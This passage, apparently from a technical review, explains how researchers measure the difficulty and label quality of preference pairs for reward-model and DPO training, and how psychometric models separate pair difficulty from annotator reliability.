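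$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} d_m, \qquad \hat\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(d_m - \hat\mu)^2}$$

Their three example pairs show what the numbers look like.

| Request | Chosen response | Rejected response | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to study efficiently for a test | "That's a tough one." | A paragraph of study advice | −5.86 | 0.75 |
| Help with an outdoor running routine | Asks what kind of running | Asks what kind of program | 0.003 | 0.22 |
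| A singer's home address | Refuses | Gives an address | 9.16 | 0.99 |

The standard deviation alone does not show whether the models agree on which response is better. It is lowest for the near-tie, where all ten models give a gap close to zero, and highest for the refusal, where all ten clearly prefer the same response and differ only on how much better it is. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern across the dataset, with the standard deviation lowest in the middle and rising toward both ends. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation helps show whether the models agree on the better response. The result is about 9 for the refusal, −8 for the study advice and 0.01 for the running routine.

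Wang and colleagues checked the mean gap by using it to sort the pairs in a separate validation set, then divided the pairs into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 relabel them. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the pairs in the highest group, 54.4% in the group near zero, and 16.4% in the lowest group. With 500 pairs, the 95% interval around 54.4% runs from about 50% to 59%, so agreement in that group was at or barely above chance. Agreement in the lowest group was far below the roughly 50% that near-ties would have produced, so most of its pairs look mislabelled, at least by GPT-4's standards. GPT-4 and the reward models might also share a bias, such as favouring longer answers, that the human annotators didn't have.

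The mean gap was negative for about 25% of pairs in the training data, meaning that the ten models on average scored the rejected response higher, even though all of them had trained on those pairs' labels. The share might have been higher if the models had never seen the labels, because training pushes the gap on every pair toward agreement with its label.

Training and running ten reward models takes a lot of compute, and the models are not fully independent because they learned from the same labels in different orders. The spread in their scores therefore mainly measures the effect of data order. If the annotators shared a bias, all ten models could learn it and give very similar scores.

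### The implicit reward gap

Computing the implicit reward gap requires two versions of a language model, one from before preference training and one from after. Qi and colleagues used an existing preference-trained model and its earlier version, so they didn't have to train anything before scoring the pairs. Deng and colleagues trained a small model with 3 billion parameters, using a short round of DPO on 2,000 randomly selected pairs, and then used it to score datasets of roughly 60,000 to 93,000 pairs.

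Deng and colleagues found that implicit gaps from models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters correlated strongly, which supports using a small model to score pairs for a larger one to save compute. The correlation shows that the measurement is repeatable, but the two models came from the same family and learned from the same kind of labels, so they could share the same errors.

The gap also depends on when it is measured. Before any preference training, the model and its reference are identical, so every pair has an implicit gap of exactly zero. Huang and colleagues wanted to select data at that point, so they replaced the usual implicit reward with one borrowed from a related method called SimPO:

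$$\hat r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the response. This is the response's average log-probability per token under the current model. It measures how natural the response seems to a model that has learned nothing yet from the preference data. The resulting gap can be large just because the rejected response has unusual wording, so two papers that both report an "implicit gap" may be measuring different things.

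How hard a pair with a strongly negative gap is to learn depends on the other training data. Deng and colleagues trained separate models on the pairs with the most positive gaps, the most negative gaps, and gaps near zero. The training loss fell about as quickly on the most negative pairs as on the most positive ones, but stayed high on the pairs near zero. This is probably because the labels on the most negative pairs follow a consistent rule, roughly the reverse of the usual one, which a model can learn when it trains only on those pairs. They become difficult only when most of the other training data follows the usual rule. Pairs with gaps near zero are difficult even by themselves, because their labels follow hardly any rule.

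### Learned step and validation loss

Two further measures come from watching a model learn. Gao and colleagues define a pair's *learned step* as the point in DPO training after which the model reliably favours the chosen response. If $\Delta_t$ is the implicit gap after $t$ training steps, then

$$\text{LS} = \min\{\,t : \Delta_s > \delta \ \text{ for every later step } s\,\}, \qquad \delta = 0.4$$

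A gap of 0.4 corresponds to a preference probability of about 0.60, so the requirement is modest, but the model must keep meeting it until training ends. Gao and colleagues calculated the learned step only for pairs that the model did not train on, because otherwise a pair could appear easy just because it came up early in training. The consistent learning order mentioned earlier comes from 300 such pairs, which they tracked through 40 training runs (four models, each trained on ten subsets of the data).

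Computing the learned step for a whole dataset takes too much computation, because the model has to score every pair after every update. A run in this experiment had 948 steps, so tracking UltraFeedback's roughly 61,000 pairs would take about 58 million evaluations. The learned step also can't distinguish among the hardest pairs, because any pair that the model never learns gets the final step as its value, whether it is a near-tie or a clear mislabel.

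Gao and colleagues therefore use *validation loss* as a substitute. They split the dataset at random into two halves, train one DPO model on each half, and have each model score the half it hasn't seen. They repeat this with three different splits, which gives six models and three losses per pair, and take the average:

$$\text{VL} = \text{average of } -\log\sigma(\hat\Delta)$$

Here $\hat\Delta$ is the implicit gap under a model that did not train on the pair. Computing it for UltraFeedback takes about 183,000 evaluations and as much training as three passes over the full dataset.

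The rank correlations between pairs' average learned step and average validation loss were 0.926, 0.923, 0.934 and 0.928 for the four models, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Validation loss is clearly a good substitute for the learned step. But a high correlation was likely because both measures come from the same implicit gap, the learned step from its history and validation loss from its final value. The correlation also doesn't explain why a pair is difficult, since a mislabelled pair would rank as hard on both measures.

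The examples that Gao and colleagues print from a set of about 7,000 pairs suggest several causes of difficulty. In the three pairs with the lowest loss, the rejected responses are written in a babyish voice, with stage directions such as "*giggle*". Near the 60% point, where performance started to decline in their experiments, the labels are correct but the tasks require skill. One task is to add an eight-digit number to a fifteen-digit number, and another is to translate from Japanese into Filipino.

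Gao and colleagues consider two of the three pairs with the highest loss mislabelled. One prompt asks whether a sentence about paying for World Cup tickets follows from a short text. The rejected response is "Yes," and the chosen one is an excited speech that never answers the question. The model had probably learned from the rest of the data that such responses are usually rejected, so it confidently predicted the opposite label. These examples show that a reasonable prediction can have a high loss when the label is wrong, but three examples can't show how common mislabels are among high-loss pairs.

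### When explicit and implicit gaps disagree

Two studies from 2025 compared the explicit gap, which comes from a reward model, with the implicit gap, which comes from the language model. In one, Deng and colleagues plotted both gaps for several datasets and found little correlation. Some pairs had a large positive implicit gap and a strongly negative explicit one, or the reverse, so a pair can be among the easiest by one measure and look mislabelled by the other.

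Their method, BeeS, gives priority to pairs on which both gaps are large and positive. It first converts each gap $m$ to a number between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{\min(\max(m, L),\, U) - L}{U - L}$$

The lower limit $L$ is −2, and the upper limit $U$ is set near the largest gaps in the data. BeeS then treats these numbers as probabilities that the label is right and combines them as if the two sources were independent:

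$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

The individual values are not true probabilities. With $U = 6$, for example, a tie gets 0.25 instead of 0.5, so BeeS penalizes near-ties by design. A very large gap from one source can also offset a poor one from the other, although BeeS's stated aim is to lower the priority of any pair with a small gap from either source.

Huang and colleagues start from a different conflict, between two rules that earlier studies recommended for selecting pairs. The first rule selects pairs with large explicit gaps, and the second selects pairs with small implicit gaps. The rules can conflict even when the two gaps are similar in size. In one example, which asks whether Tabasco sauce and hot sauce are the same, the explicit gap is 6.9 and the implicit gap is 6.3, so the first rule keeps the pair and the second drops it. In another example, both gaps are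 small, so the first rule drops the pair and the second keeps it.

Their solution, called *alignment potential*, subtracts one absolute gap from the other:

$$M_{AP} = |\text{explicit gap}| - |\text{implicit gap}|$$

In the theory behind DPO, a perfectly trained model's implicit reward gap equals the true reward gap, so the difference between the two gaps shows how much the model still has to learn from a pair. For the Tabasco pair, the difference is only 0.6, so the model has little left to learn from it.

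The absolute values are meant to handle reward-model errors. In the Zulu example, the explicit gap was +6.2 and the implicit gap was −5.5, because the language model rightly favoured "No answer". Without absolute values, the difference would be 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, and the mislabelled pair would rank among the most valuable. With them, the difference is 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel 1,000 of the top-ranked pairs under each version, and its labels matched the existing ones more often for the version with absolute values.

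However, alignment potential doesn't show whether the language model is right or wrong. A pair with gaps of +6.2 and +5.5 also scores 0.7, even though the language model has already learned the correct preference. If the reward model is right and the language model is confidently wrong, the metric gives low priority to the pair that could correct the mistake.

The next table applies both methods to invented pairs with the same explicit gap, using $U = 6$ for BeeS.

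| Explicit gap | Implicit gap | BeeS | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | +5 | 0.98 | 0 |
| +5 | +2 | 0.88 | 3 |
| +5 | 0 | 0.70 | 5 |
| +5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods reject the last pair, where the two scorers contradict each other. BeeS ranks the first pair highest because both scorers support the label, while alignment potential ranks the third pair highest because the language model hasn't yet learned the difference. Each method improved training in its own paper's experiments. Deng and colleagues measure the implicit gap after a short round of DPO, while Huang and colleagues measure it before any preference training, so the two gaps are different quantities.

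In practice, alignment potential also depends on a tuned weight. The two gaps have different scales, so Huang and colleagues divide each by its standard deviation and multiply the implicit gap by a weight chosen from values between 0.25 and 5. A small weight makes the ranking follow the explicit gap, and a large one makes it favour pairs with small implicit gaps. Because of this rescaling and the use of SimPO's reward instead of DPO's, the result is no longer exactly the distance to a perfectly trained model.

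### Which kind of difficulty does each measure detect?

The table shows the expected results from an accurate outside reward model and from validation loss for each of the four kinds of difficulty, with mislabelled pairs for comparison.

| Kind of pair | Signed gap from an accurate outside reward model | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | Close to 0 | Around 0.69 |
| Hidden factual error, correct label | Large and positive | Low if the model can detect the error |
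| Evenly divided tastes | Depends on whose taste the reward model learned | Around 0.69 on average |
| Correct label, distinction beyond the model | Large and positive | 0.69 or higher |
| Clear difference, wrong label | Large and negative | Well above 0.69 |

Neither measure is enough by itself. A loss of 0.69 could mean a near-tie, a divided population or a distinction that the model can't represent. An outside reward model can help separate near-ties from distinctions the model can't represent, because only the latter should have a large gap. It can also separate mislabels from correct labels that are too hard for the model, since the gaps have opposite signs. Both uses depend on the reward model being accurate on the pairs in question, and reward models are often weakest on these pairs.

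Stored ratings work like scores from an outside reward model, but on a coarser scale. None of the measures directly shows how hard a comparison is for a human annotator. If a reward model detects a false statement in one response, it gives the pair a large score gap, even if most people would miss the error. A small gap also doesn't reliably identify differences of taste, as Zhang and colleagues found for standard reward models.

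### Judging labels with a model that learned from them

Many of these measures judge preference labels with a model trained on those same labels. If the model has seen a pair in training, it may have memorised the label, and a mislabelled pair can then look easy. Scoring only pairs that the model hasn't seen removes this problem, and Gao and colleagues do this by splitting the data into halves.

Scoring pairs the model wasn't trained on doesn't remove biases that run through the whole dataset. Suppose annotators comparing near-ties choose the longer response 70% of the time, whatever its quality, and the model learns this habit. On an unseen near-tie, a label favouring the longer response has a loss of 0.36, and a label favouring the shorter one has a loss of 1.20. The higher loss would make the pair look difficult or mislabelled even if the annotator had read both responses carefully and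 correctly chosen the shorter one.

An outside reward model avoids the problem only if it did not produce the labels. In the datasets that Huang and colleagues used, a reward model had scored the responses, and the higher-scoring one was labeled as chosen. The explicit gap came from the same reward model, so it could never be negative or reveal a wrong label. The implicit gap was therefore the only warning sign in the Zulu example.

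GPT-4 provides another judgment, but it may share biases with the models it is checking. Of the validation results above, only Lin and colleagues' comparison with annotators' stated confidence uses a human measure of difficulty, and it relies on annotators knowing how sure they should be. Several independent human labels per pair would test difficulty more directly, provided that the analysis can separate the effects of difficult pairs from those of unreliable annotators.

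## How do psychometric models separate pair difficulty from annotator reliability?

Two annotators who each mislabel a fifth of their pairs may not be equally reliable, because one may have judged mostly near-ties and the other mostly clear cases. Examiners face the same problem when students sit different tests. Psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and attitudes, handles it with item response theory, a family of models in which each answer depends on a property of the person and properties of the question. Fitting such a model to a table of people's answers gives estimates of both the person's property and the question's properties.

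### From test questions to comparisons

The simplest version is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It places each person's ability $\theta$ and each question's difficulty $b$ on the same scale:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta - b)$$

Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and someone one unit above it has a 73% chance. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a person and a question in place of two responses. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination $a$ for each question, which controls how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

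$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

Two questions can have the same difficulty but different discriminations, such as 2 and 0.5. A person one unit above that difficulty answers them correctly 88% and 62% of the time, and a person one unit below does so 12% and 38% of the time. The second question is therefore harder for the stronger person and easier for the weaker one. The Rasch model doesn't allow this, because it gives all questions the same discrimination. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, explain that researchers in the Rasch tradition keep this restriction on purpose. If the data don't fit, they look for a fault in the questions, the raters or the concept rather than adding parameters to make the model fit.

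Sachdeva and Boudol apply a Rasch model to ratings of hateful comments, in which each rater has a *severity*. A more severe rater needs a more hateful comment before choosing a given rating. Severity is different from unreliability, since a severe rater can be consistent. It also cancels out in comparisons, because if a severe annotator marks both responses down by one point, the gap between them stays the same. A model of comparisons therefore needs another way for annotators to differ.

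The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had already supplied the main idea in 1927, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. Each time a person judges something, the impression it makes varies around a typical value, and the person picks whichever item made the stronger impression on that occasion. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the typical values, $v_1$ and $v_2$ the spreads around them, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two impressions, then

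$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{v_1^2 + v_2^2 - 2\rho\, v_1 v_2}$$

where $x_{12}$ is the point on the normal curve that corresponds to the share of judgments favouring the first item. With a distance of 1 and uncorrelated impressions, people pick the better item 76% of the time if both spreads are 1, but only 59% of the time if both are 3. In the full law, then, a pair can be difficult because the items are close or because impressions of them vary a lot, as they might for two long technical answers.

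Researchers usually work with a special case called Case V, in which all spreads are equal and uncorrelated, so only the distance matters. Replacing the normal curve with the logistic one gives the Bradley–Terry model. Neither version assumes that an individual judgment has a right answer. Both predict an even split when the distance is zero.

### Giving each annotator a slope

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, let the spread depend on the person. They divide the noise in annotator $k$'s impressions by a number $\theta_k$, so a high value means little noise. In the logistic version, the chance that annotator $k$ prefers the first response is

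$$P_k(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(\theta_k\,(r_1 - r_2)\big)$$

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, derive the same formula from the two-parameter model to rank chatbots by people's votes. They replace the question's discrimination, which is the slope in that model, with a slope for each annotator. A slope of 0 means that the annotator chooses at random, and a negative slope means that the annotator tends to choose the worse response.

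The table gives the chance that each of two annotators picks the better response.

| | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator with slope 2 | 0.73 | 0.998 |
| Annotator with slope 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.82 |

Accuracy depends only on the product of slope and gap, so the second annotator needs a gap of 2 to match the first annotator's accuracy at a gap of 0.5. Both are at 50% on an exact tie, so labels on near-ties carry almost no information about who is reliable. Very easy pairs also carry little, since nearly everyone gets them right. The two annotators' accuracy differs most, by about 27 percentage points, at a gap of about 1.4.

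Ignoring the differences between annotators distorts the gaps. *PEBS* (2026) points out that standard reward-model training drops the annotator's identity and fits an average rater who matches no actual person. If the two annotators above label equal shares of the data, the better response wins 65% of the votes in the first pair and 91% in the second. From these votes, a Bradley–Terry model without slopes would estimate gaps of about 0.6 and 2.3. The second gap would appear to be less than four times the first, when it is actually six times the first.

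The slope formula puts the pairs in the same order of difficulty for everyone with a positive slope. If a mathematician finds two proofs easy to compare and two poems hard, and a poet finds the opposite, no choice of slopes and gaps can represent both people.

### Lapses, habits and right answers

An annotator can also see the difference clearly and still give the wrong label, for instance by clicking without reading. Crowd-BT, a model that Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, represents errors as reversals. The annotator's preference follows the Bradley–Terry model, but the annotator reports it with probability $\eta_k$ and reports the opposite otherwise:

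$$P_k(y_1 \succ y_2) = \eta_k\,\sigma(r_1 - r_2) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(r_2 - r_1)$$

A perfect annotator has $\eta = 1$, a random one has 0.5, and one who always reverses has 0. A pair is again difficult when the gap is small, but reliability now affects easy pairs most. With $\eta = 0.9$, an annotator never exceeds 90% accuracy, however large the gap, whereas an annotator with a slope of 0.5 reaches 99% at a gap of 10.

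The two models make different predictions, so labels on both close and clear pairs could show which one fits an annotator better. Suppose Crowd-BT treats the first annotator in the table as perfect, which doubles the gaps to 1 and 6. Matching the second annotator would then require $\eta = 0.63$ on the close pair and 0.82 on the clear one, so no single value fits both. Jin and colleagues object that Crowd-BT drops Thurstone's explanation of where errors come from. Chen and colleagues object that an earlier model with annotator-specific noise doesn't distinguish random annotators from those who reverse the labels, a problem that allowing negative slopes solves.

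Some annotators make systematic errors, such as favouring one side of the screen. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) notes that Crowd-BT assigns such an annotator an $\eta$ near 0.5 and so gets no information from their labels. The paper's model, factorBT, assumes that an annotator answers from the reward gap with some probability and otherwise reacts to irrelevant features, such as position. An annotator who judges the responses 80% of the time, and otherwise picks the second one 90% of the time, would choose the second response in 58% of pairs with equal rewards. Estimating this position bias requires a record of where each response appeared.

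GLAD takes a different approach, because it assumes that every question has a right answer. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues presented it in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009) for labelling images, for example deciding whether a smile shows real enjoyment. Annotator $k$ has an ability $\alpha_k$, image $j$ has an easiness $\beta_j$ above zero, and

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\alpha_k \beta_j)$$

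In GLAD, the difficulty of image $j$ is $1/\beta_j$. Whitehill and colleagues describe GLAD as item response theory without an answer key, because it must infer the correct labels as well as image difficulty and annotator ability.

For preference pairs, the correct label in GLAD would be the better response. If easiness equals the size of the reward gap, GLAD gives exactly the probabilities in the table above. But reward gaps must add up across pairs, so if A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 2, A must beat C by 3. GLAD sets each pair's easiness separately, so a response with a hidden factual error can be much worse than the other response and still be hard to tell apart from it. In most preference datasets, each response appears in only one pair, so the adding-up constraint doesn't apply and this difference between the models disappears. Low easiness also doesn't show whether a pair is a near-tie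 or requires expert knowledge to judge. For a true tie, GLAD can estimate an easiness near zero, but it will still estimate which response is "correct".

An older method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, gives each annotator a table of error rates. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply it to preferences with three possible true labels: the first response is better, the second is better, or they tie. For each true label, the table holds the annotator's chance of giving each of the three labels. It can show, for instance, that an annotator often labels a pair a tie when one response is better. The annotator's reliability is the average chance of giving the true label.

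Huang, Zong and colleagues argue that this score doesn't penalise people who happened to label ambiguous pairs, but that holds only if the ambiguous pairs are true ties. Suppose two annotators both have a slope of 1, and one labels pairs with a gap of 0.5 while the other labels pairs with a gap of 3. The first would be right 62% of the time and the second 95%. The method doesn't measure how difficult a pair is when one response is better, so it would rate the first annotator as much less reliable.

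| Model | What makes a pair difficult | Does it assume a right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch and two-parameter models | A question's difficulty is high relative to the person's ability | Yes, and the examiner knows it |
| Thurstone's full law | The items are close, or impressions of them vary a lot | No |
| Bradley–Terry with annotator slopes | The reward gap is small | No |
| Crowd-BT | The reward gap is small | No fixed one; the annotator reports or reverses a preference that itself varies |
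| GLAD | Its easiness is low, for any reason | Yes, one of two labels |
| Dawid–Skene with ties | Nothing, beyond whether it is a tie | Yes, one of three labels |

Models based on reward gaps can also handle ties. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on the emotions that media express and evoke, uses a formula by Rao and Kupper with a shared tie margin $m$. The probability of preferring the first response is $\sigma(\text{gap} - m)$, the probability of preferring the second is $\sigma(-\text{gap} - m)$, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. With a margin of 0.5, annotators would declare a tie on 24% of pairs with no gap and on 5% of pairs with a gap of 3.

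### Fitting the model to a table of votes

The gaps and slopes are both unknown at the start, and estimating either requires the other. The fitting procedure usually estimates the gaps as if the slopes were known, then estimates the slopes from those gaps, and repeats until the values settle.

The votes below are invented. Five annotators judged the same six pairs, and each entry shows which response they preferred.

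| Pair | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dan | Eve | Gap, first pass | Gap, second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.57 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.22 |

A positive gap favours response 1. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, derive formulas for fitting the slope model. At the start, and with each response in only one pair, they reduce to

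$$\text{gap}_j = \frac{2\sum_k \theta_k x_{kj}}{\sum_k \theta_k^2}, \qquad \theta_k = \frac{2\sum_j \text{gap}_j\, x_{kj}}{\sum_j \text{gap}_j^2}$$

where $x_{kj}$ is 1 if annotator $k$ chose response 1 of pair $j$ and −1 if they chose response 2.

Each annotator's slope starts at 1, so the estimated gap for each pair depends only on its vote count. A 5–0 vote gives a gap of 2, a 4–1 vote gives 1.2, and a 3–2 vote gives 0.4.

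Re-weighting the annotators with these gaps gives Ann and Eve slopes of 1.30, Ben and Cara 1.09, and Dan 0.22. Ben, Cara and Dan each sided with the minority twice, so a simple count of disagreements would rate them equally. Dan's slope is much lower because he disagreed on pairs that everyone else found clear, while Ben and Cara disagreed on close ones.

Repeating the estimate with the new slopes makes pairs 2 and 3 look clearer than before, since Dan cast the only dissenting vote on each. Pair 4 switches sides because Ann and Eve have a combined weight of 2.61, against 2.39 for Ben, Cara and Dan. Its new gap is almost zero, so it is more sensible to read pair 4 as a near-tie than to conclude that the majority was wrong.

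One more update of the slopes lowers Dan's to −0.26. The model would now treat his vote for a response as weak evidence *against* it, and six labels are thin support for that conclusion. Fitting procedures guard against this with a prior, an assumption about likely values that has most influence when data are scarce. Whitehill and colleagues centre their prior for ability on 1, and they suggest making negative values very unlikely if few annotators are expected to reverse their answers. A prior also keeps the estimated gap of a unanimous pair finite. Without one, the estimate would grow without limit, because a larger gap always makes five votes out of five more probable.

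The full procedure of Shejole and colleagues also recalculates a correction factor for every label between rounds, which lets the gaps of clear pairs grow further. Each round makes the observed votes at least as probable as before, but the procedure can settle on a solution that is not the best.

### What the votes cannot determine

Gaps and slopes share a scale, so multiplying all the gaps by 2 and halving all the slopes leaves every probability unchanged. For example, gaps of 0.5 and 3 with slopes of 2 and 0.5 fit any set of votes exactly as well as gaps of 1 and 6 with slopes of 1 and 0.25. The same votes could therefore come from careful people judging close pairs or careless people judging clear ones.

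Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2013), in *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data*, face the same problem with ratings because expertise and easiness appear in their model only as a product. They fix the scale with a prior on easiness. Liu and colleagues make the slopes add up to 1, and Shejole and colleagues rescale the rewards to a standard spread. Each choice fixes the scale, but none adds evidence about how reliable the annotators are as a group. Shejole and colleagues call an annotator with a slope of 1 ideal, but after their rescaling, a slope of 1 may not mean the same thing in different datasets. Crowd-BT avoids the problem only by assuming that a perfect annotator has a slope of exactly 1.

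Reversing the sign of every gap and every slope leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a solution in which the majority is always wrong fits the votes equally well. To choose between the two solutions, Liu and colleagues assume that most annotators label responsibly. Their rule requires only that the slopes have a positive sum, however, so one annotator with a slope of 5 could outweigh four with slopes of −1. Chen and colleagues start the fitting with every annotator at $\eta = 1$, and recommend expert-labelled pairs if many annotators may be unreliable. Without outside labels, the model treats a mistake shared by most annotators as correct. If most of them favour length over accuracy, the few who check the facts may get low or negative slopes.

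**Difficulty from a single label.** If a pair has one label and its responses appear nowhere else, a large score gap fits the label however hard the pair really is. Bradley–Terry fitting needs a chain of wins from every item to every other, or some scores become infinite. Chen and colleagues solve this by adding an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against each real one. If these imaginary results have the same weight as real labels and the annotator is perfect, every isolated pair with one label, which would include the cat's egg and "INFUSE" pairs, gets a gap of about 1.06, a number that comes entirely from the imaginary comparisons.

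Single labels become informative when the pairs are connected. On Chatbot Arena, for instance, the same models appear in thousands of comparisons. Lakshminarayanan and Teh let all items in a category, such as results for the same search query, share one difficulty. A reward model connects pairs through their text, which makes it possible to estimate an annotator's slope from many single labels. The accuracy of that estimate depends on whether the reward model gets the gaps right. Estimating any difficulty that the gap doesn't capture, such as the need for specialist knowledge, still requires several labels on the same pair or on pairs known to be similar.

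### Why anonymous labels hide disagreement

Even with more labels per pair, anonymous labels may not show how much a pair's reward gap varies from person to person. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) consider a population in which each type of person has their own reward function. They prove that no M-estimator can estimate this variance consistently from anonymous labels. M-estimators are methods that minimise an average loss over the data, including maximum likelihood and most other training methods. A consistent estimate would converge on the true value as the data grew without limit.

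In the gift-necklace example, unlimited anonymous labels reveal only the share of people who choose each response. That share is 50% both when everyone has a gap of 0 and when half have a gap of 3 and half have a gap of −3, even though the variance of the gap is 0 in the first case and 9 in the second.

Shirali and colleagues also prove that anonymous labels aren't enough to determine which response has the higher average reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer the first response by 1.5 and 40% prefer the second by 3. The first gets 51% of the votes, but the second has the higher average reward, by 0.3. If everyone instead preferred the first response by 0.04, it would still get 51% of the votes, but it would have the higher average reward.

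Knowing which labels came from the same person changes this. Let $p_u$ be the chance that person $u$ picks the first response. The average of $p_u^2$ is the chance that one person, judging the pair twice independently, picks the first response both times. Subtracting the square of the average $p_u$ gives the variance of these chances across people. Shirali and colleagues then convert it to the scale of reward gaps:

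$$V \approx \frac{\text{average of } p_u^2 - (\text{average of } p_u)^2}{\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2}$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function. For two identical responses, the top line is $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$. For the divided population it is $0.455 - 0.25 = 0.205$, and dividing by $0.25^2$ gives about 3.3. The method thus detects the disagreement but greatly underestimates it, since the true variance is 9. The conversion treats the logistic curve as a straight line, which works well only for mild disagreement. With gaps of 0.5 and −0.5, it gives 0.24 against a true variance of 0.25.

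Shirali and colleagues estimate the variance for a pair without needing anyone to judge it twice. They train a model to predict how one person's choices on two different comparisons are related, then enter the same pair as both comparisons. This requires extrapolation, because the training data may contain no repeated comparisons. It also assumes that a person's errors on the two occasions are independent. The method only needs the dataset to keep a random code for each annotator, but removing those codes makes the disagreement impossible to recover without further assumptions.

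### Carelessness or a minority preference?

Even with annotator codes, a model with one shared set of rewards can account for someone who often disagrees only by assigning them a low reliability. Liu and colleagues prove that if two annotators label the same comparisons, the one with the higher slope agrees more closely with the overall ranking. The slope therefore measures agreement with a consensus, which may be wrong. *E³mo-Bench* similarly cautions that its own reliability estimates depend on the task and are not independent measurements of accuracy.

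An annotator might agree with everyone about factual errors but firmly prefer short answers, while most others prefer long ones. If the two kinds of pairs are equally common and have gaps of the same size, the agreements and disagreements cancel in the slope formula, and the annotator's fitted slope is 0, the same as for someone who clicks at random. An annotator with no preference on most pairs, the case that concerns Ghafouri and colleagues, would also get a slope near 0.

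Whether the consensus is a fair standard depends on the task. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses annotator slopes for judgments such as how hard a delivery route is. It attributes disagreement between couriers to differences in expertise, which is reasonable because a route takes a certain amount of energy whatever anyone thinks. There is no such external measure of how long a good answer should be. Liu and colleagues propose warning or excluding annotators with low slopes and paying more to those with high ones. In a dataset about taste, these rules would remove minority preferences and pay the remaining annotators to guess what the majority wants.

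Several kinds of additional data can distinguish between the explanations. The table shows what to expect from four annotators who could all have low fitted slopes.

| Annotator | Same response chosen on a repeat | Same response chosen with the order swapped | Accuracy on pairs with a checkable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | About 50% | About 50% | About 50% |
| Always picks the second response | 100% | 0% | About 50% |
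| Has a firm minority preference | High | High | High |
| Lacks specialist knowledge | Near 50% where they guess | Near 50% where they guess | Low on specialist pairs, high on others |

Repeating a pair works best after a delay, because an annotator who remembers the first choice may copy it. Pairs with a checkable answer need labels from outside the group of annotators. Chen and colleagues suggest that where experts are unavailable, a pair can serve as a test if more than ten annotators judged it and at least 90% agreed. For pairs that depend on taste, such a test would count a widely shared preference as correct and mark the minority as wrong.

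Overlapping labels also help, because annotators with low slopes who agree with one another far more often than chance probably share a preference or a habit. Researchers can also look at which pairs an annotator disagrees on. Sachdeva and Boudol test whether a rater's strictness changes with the survey item, the order of the questions or the group that a comment targets. Researchers could apply the same idea to preference data by fitting separate slopes for pairs that differ mainly in accuracy, length or tone. The annotator who prefers short answers would then have a high slope for accuracy and a negative one for length, while an annotator who clicks at random would have slopes near 0 for both.

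## How well do psychometric models work on real judgments, and how many labels do they need?

Researchers have mostly tested annotator-aware models on data in which people compare a limited number of items many times. In a typical preference dataset, a response usually appears in one pair. Four studies compare an annotator-aware model with a simpler one that treats all annotators alike. *PEBS* adjusts a reward model's scores to each rater. Liu and colleagues use am-ELO to rank chatbots from votes on Chatbot Arena. Shejole and colleagues rank faces by age and passages by reading difficulty. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) ranks chatbots and image-compression methods.

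| Study and data | Annotators | Judgments | Result with all annotators alike | Result with an annotator model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PEBS*, ratings of chatbot responses | 1,394 | 6 to 144 per person | Typical error of 25.5 points out of 100 | 23.3 points |
| Liu and colleagues, chatbot votes | 42 | 4,321, about 23 per pair of chatbots | AUC of 0.750 | 0.758 |
| Shejole and colleagues, faces | 4,091 | 250,249, about 55 per face | 79.0% of pairs in the right order | 79.2% |
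| Shejole and colleagues, passages | 624 | 11,763, about 50 per passage | 68.0% of pairs in the right order | 69.6% |
| Aczel and colleagues, image compression, screened raters | 50 | Many comparisons among 28 methods | Right winner in 98.9% of resamples | 99.9% |
| Aczel and colleagues, image compression, unscreened raters | 62 | Many comparisons among 28 methods | Right winner in 23.6% of resamples | 61.4% |

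AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen win a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen loss. A resample is a new dataset that Aczel and colleagues made by drawing raters at random from the original, with repeats allowed.

### Adjusting a reward model to each rater

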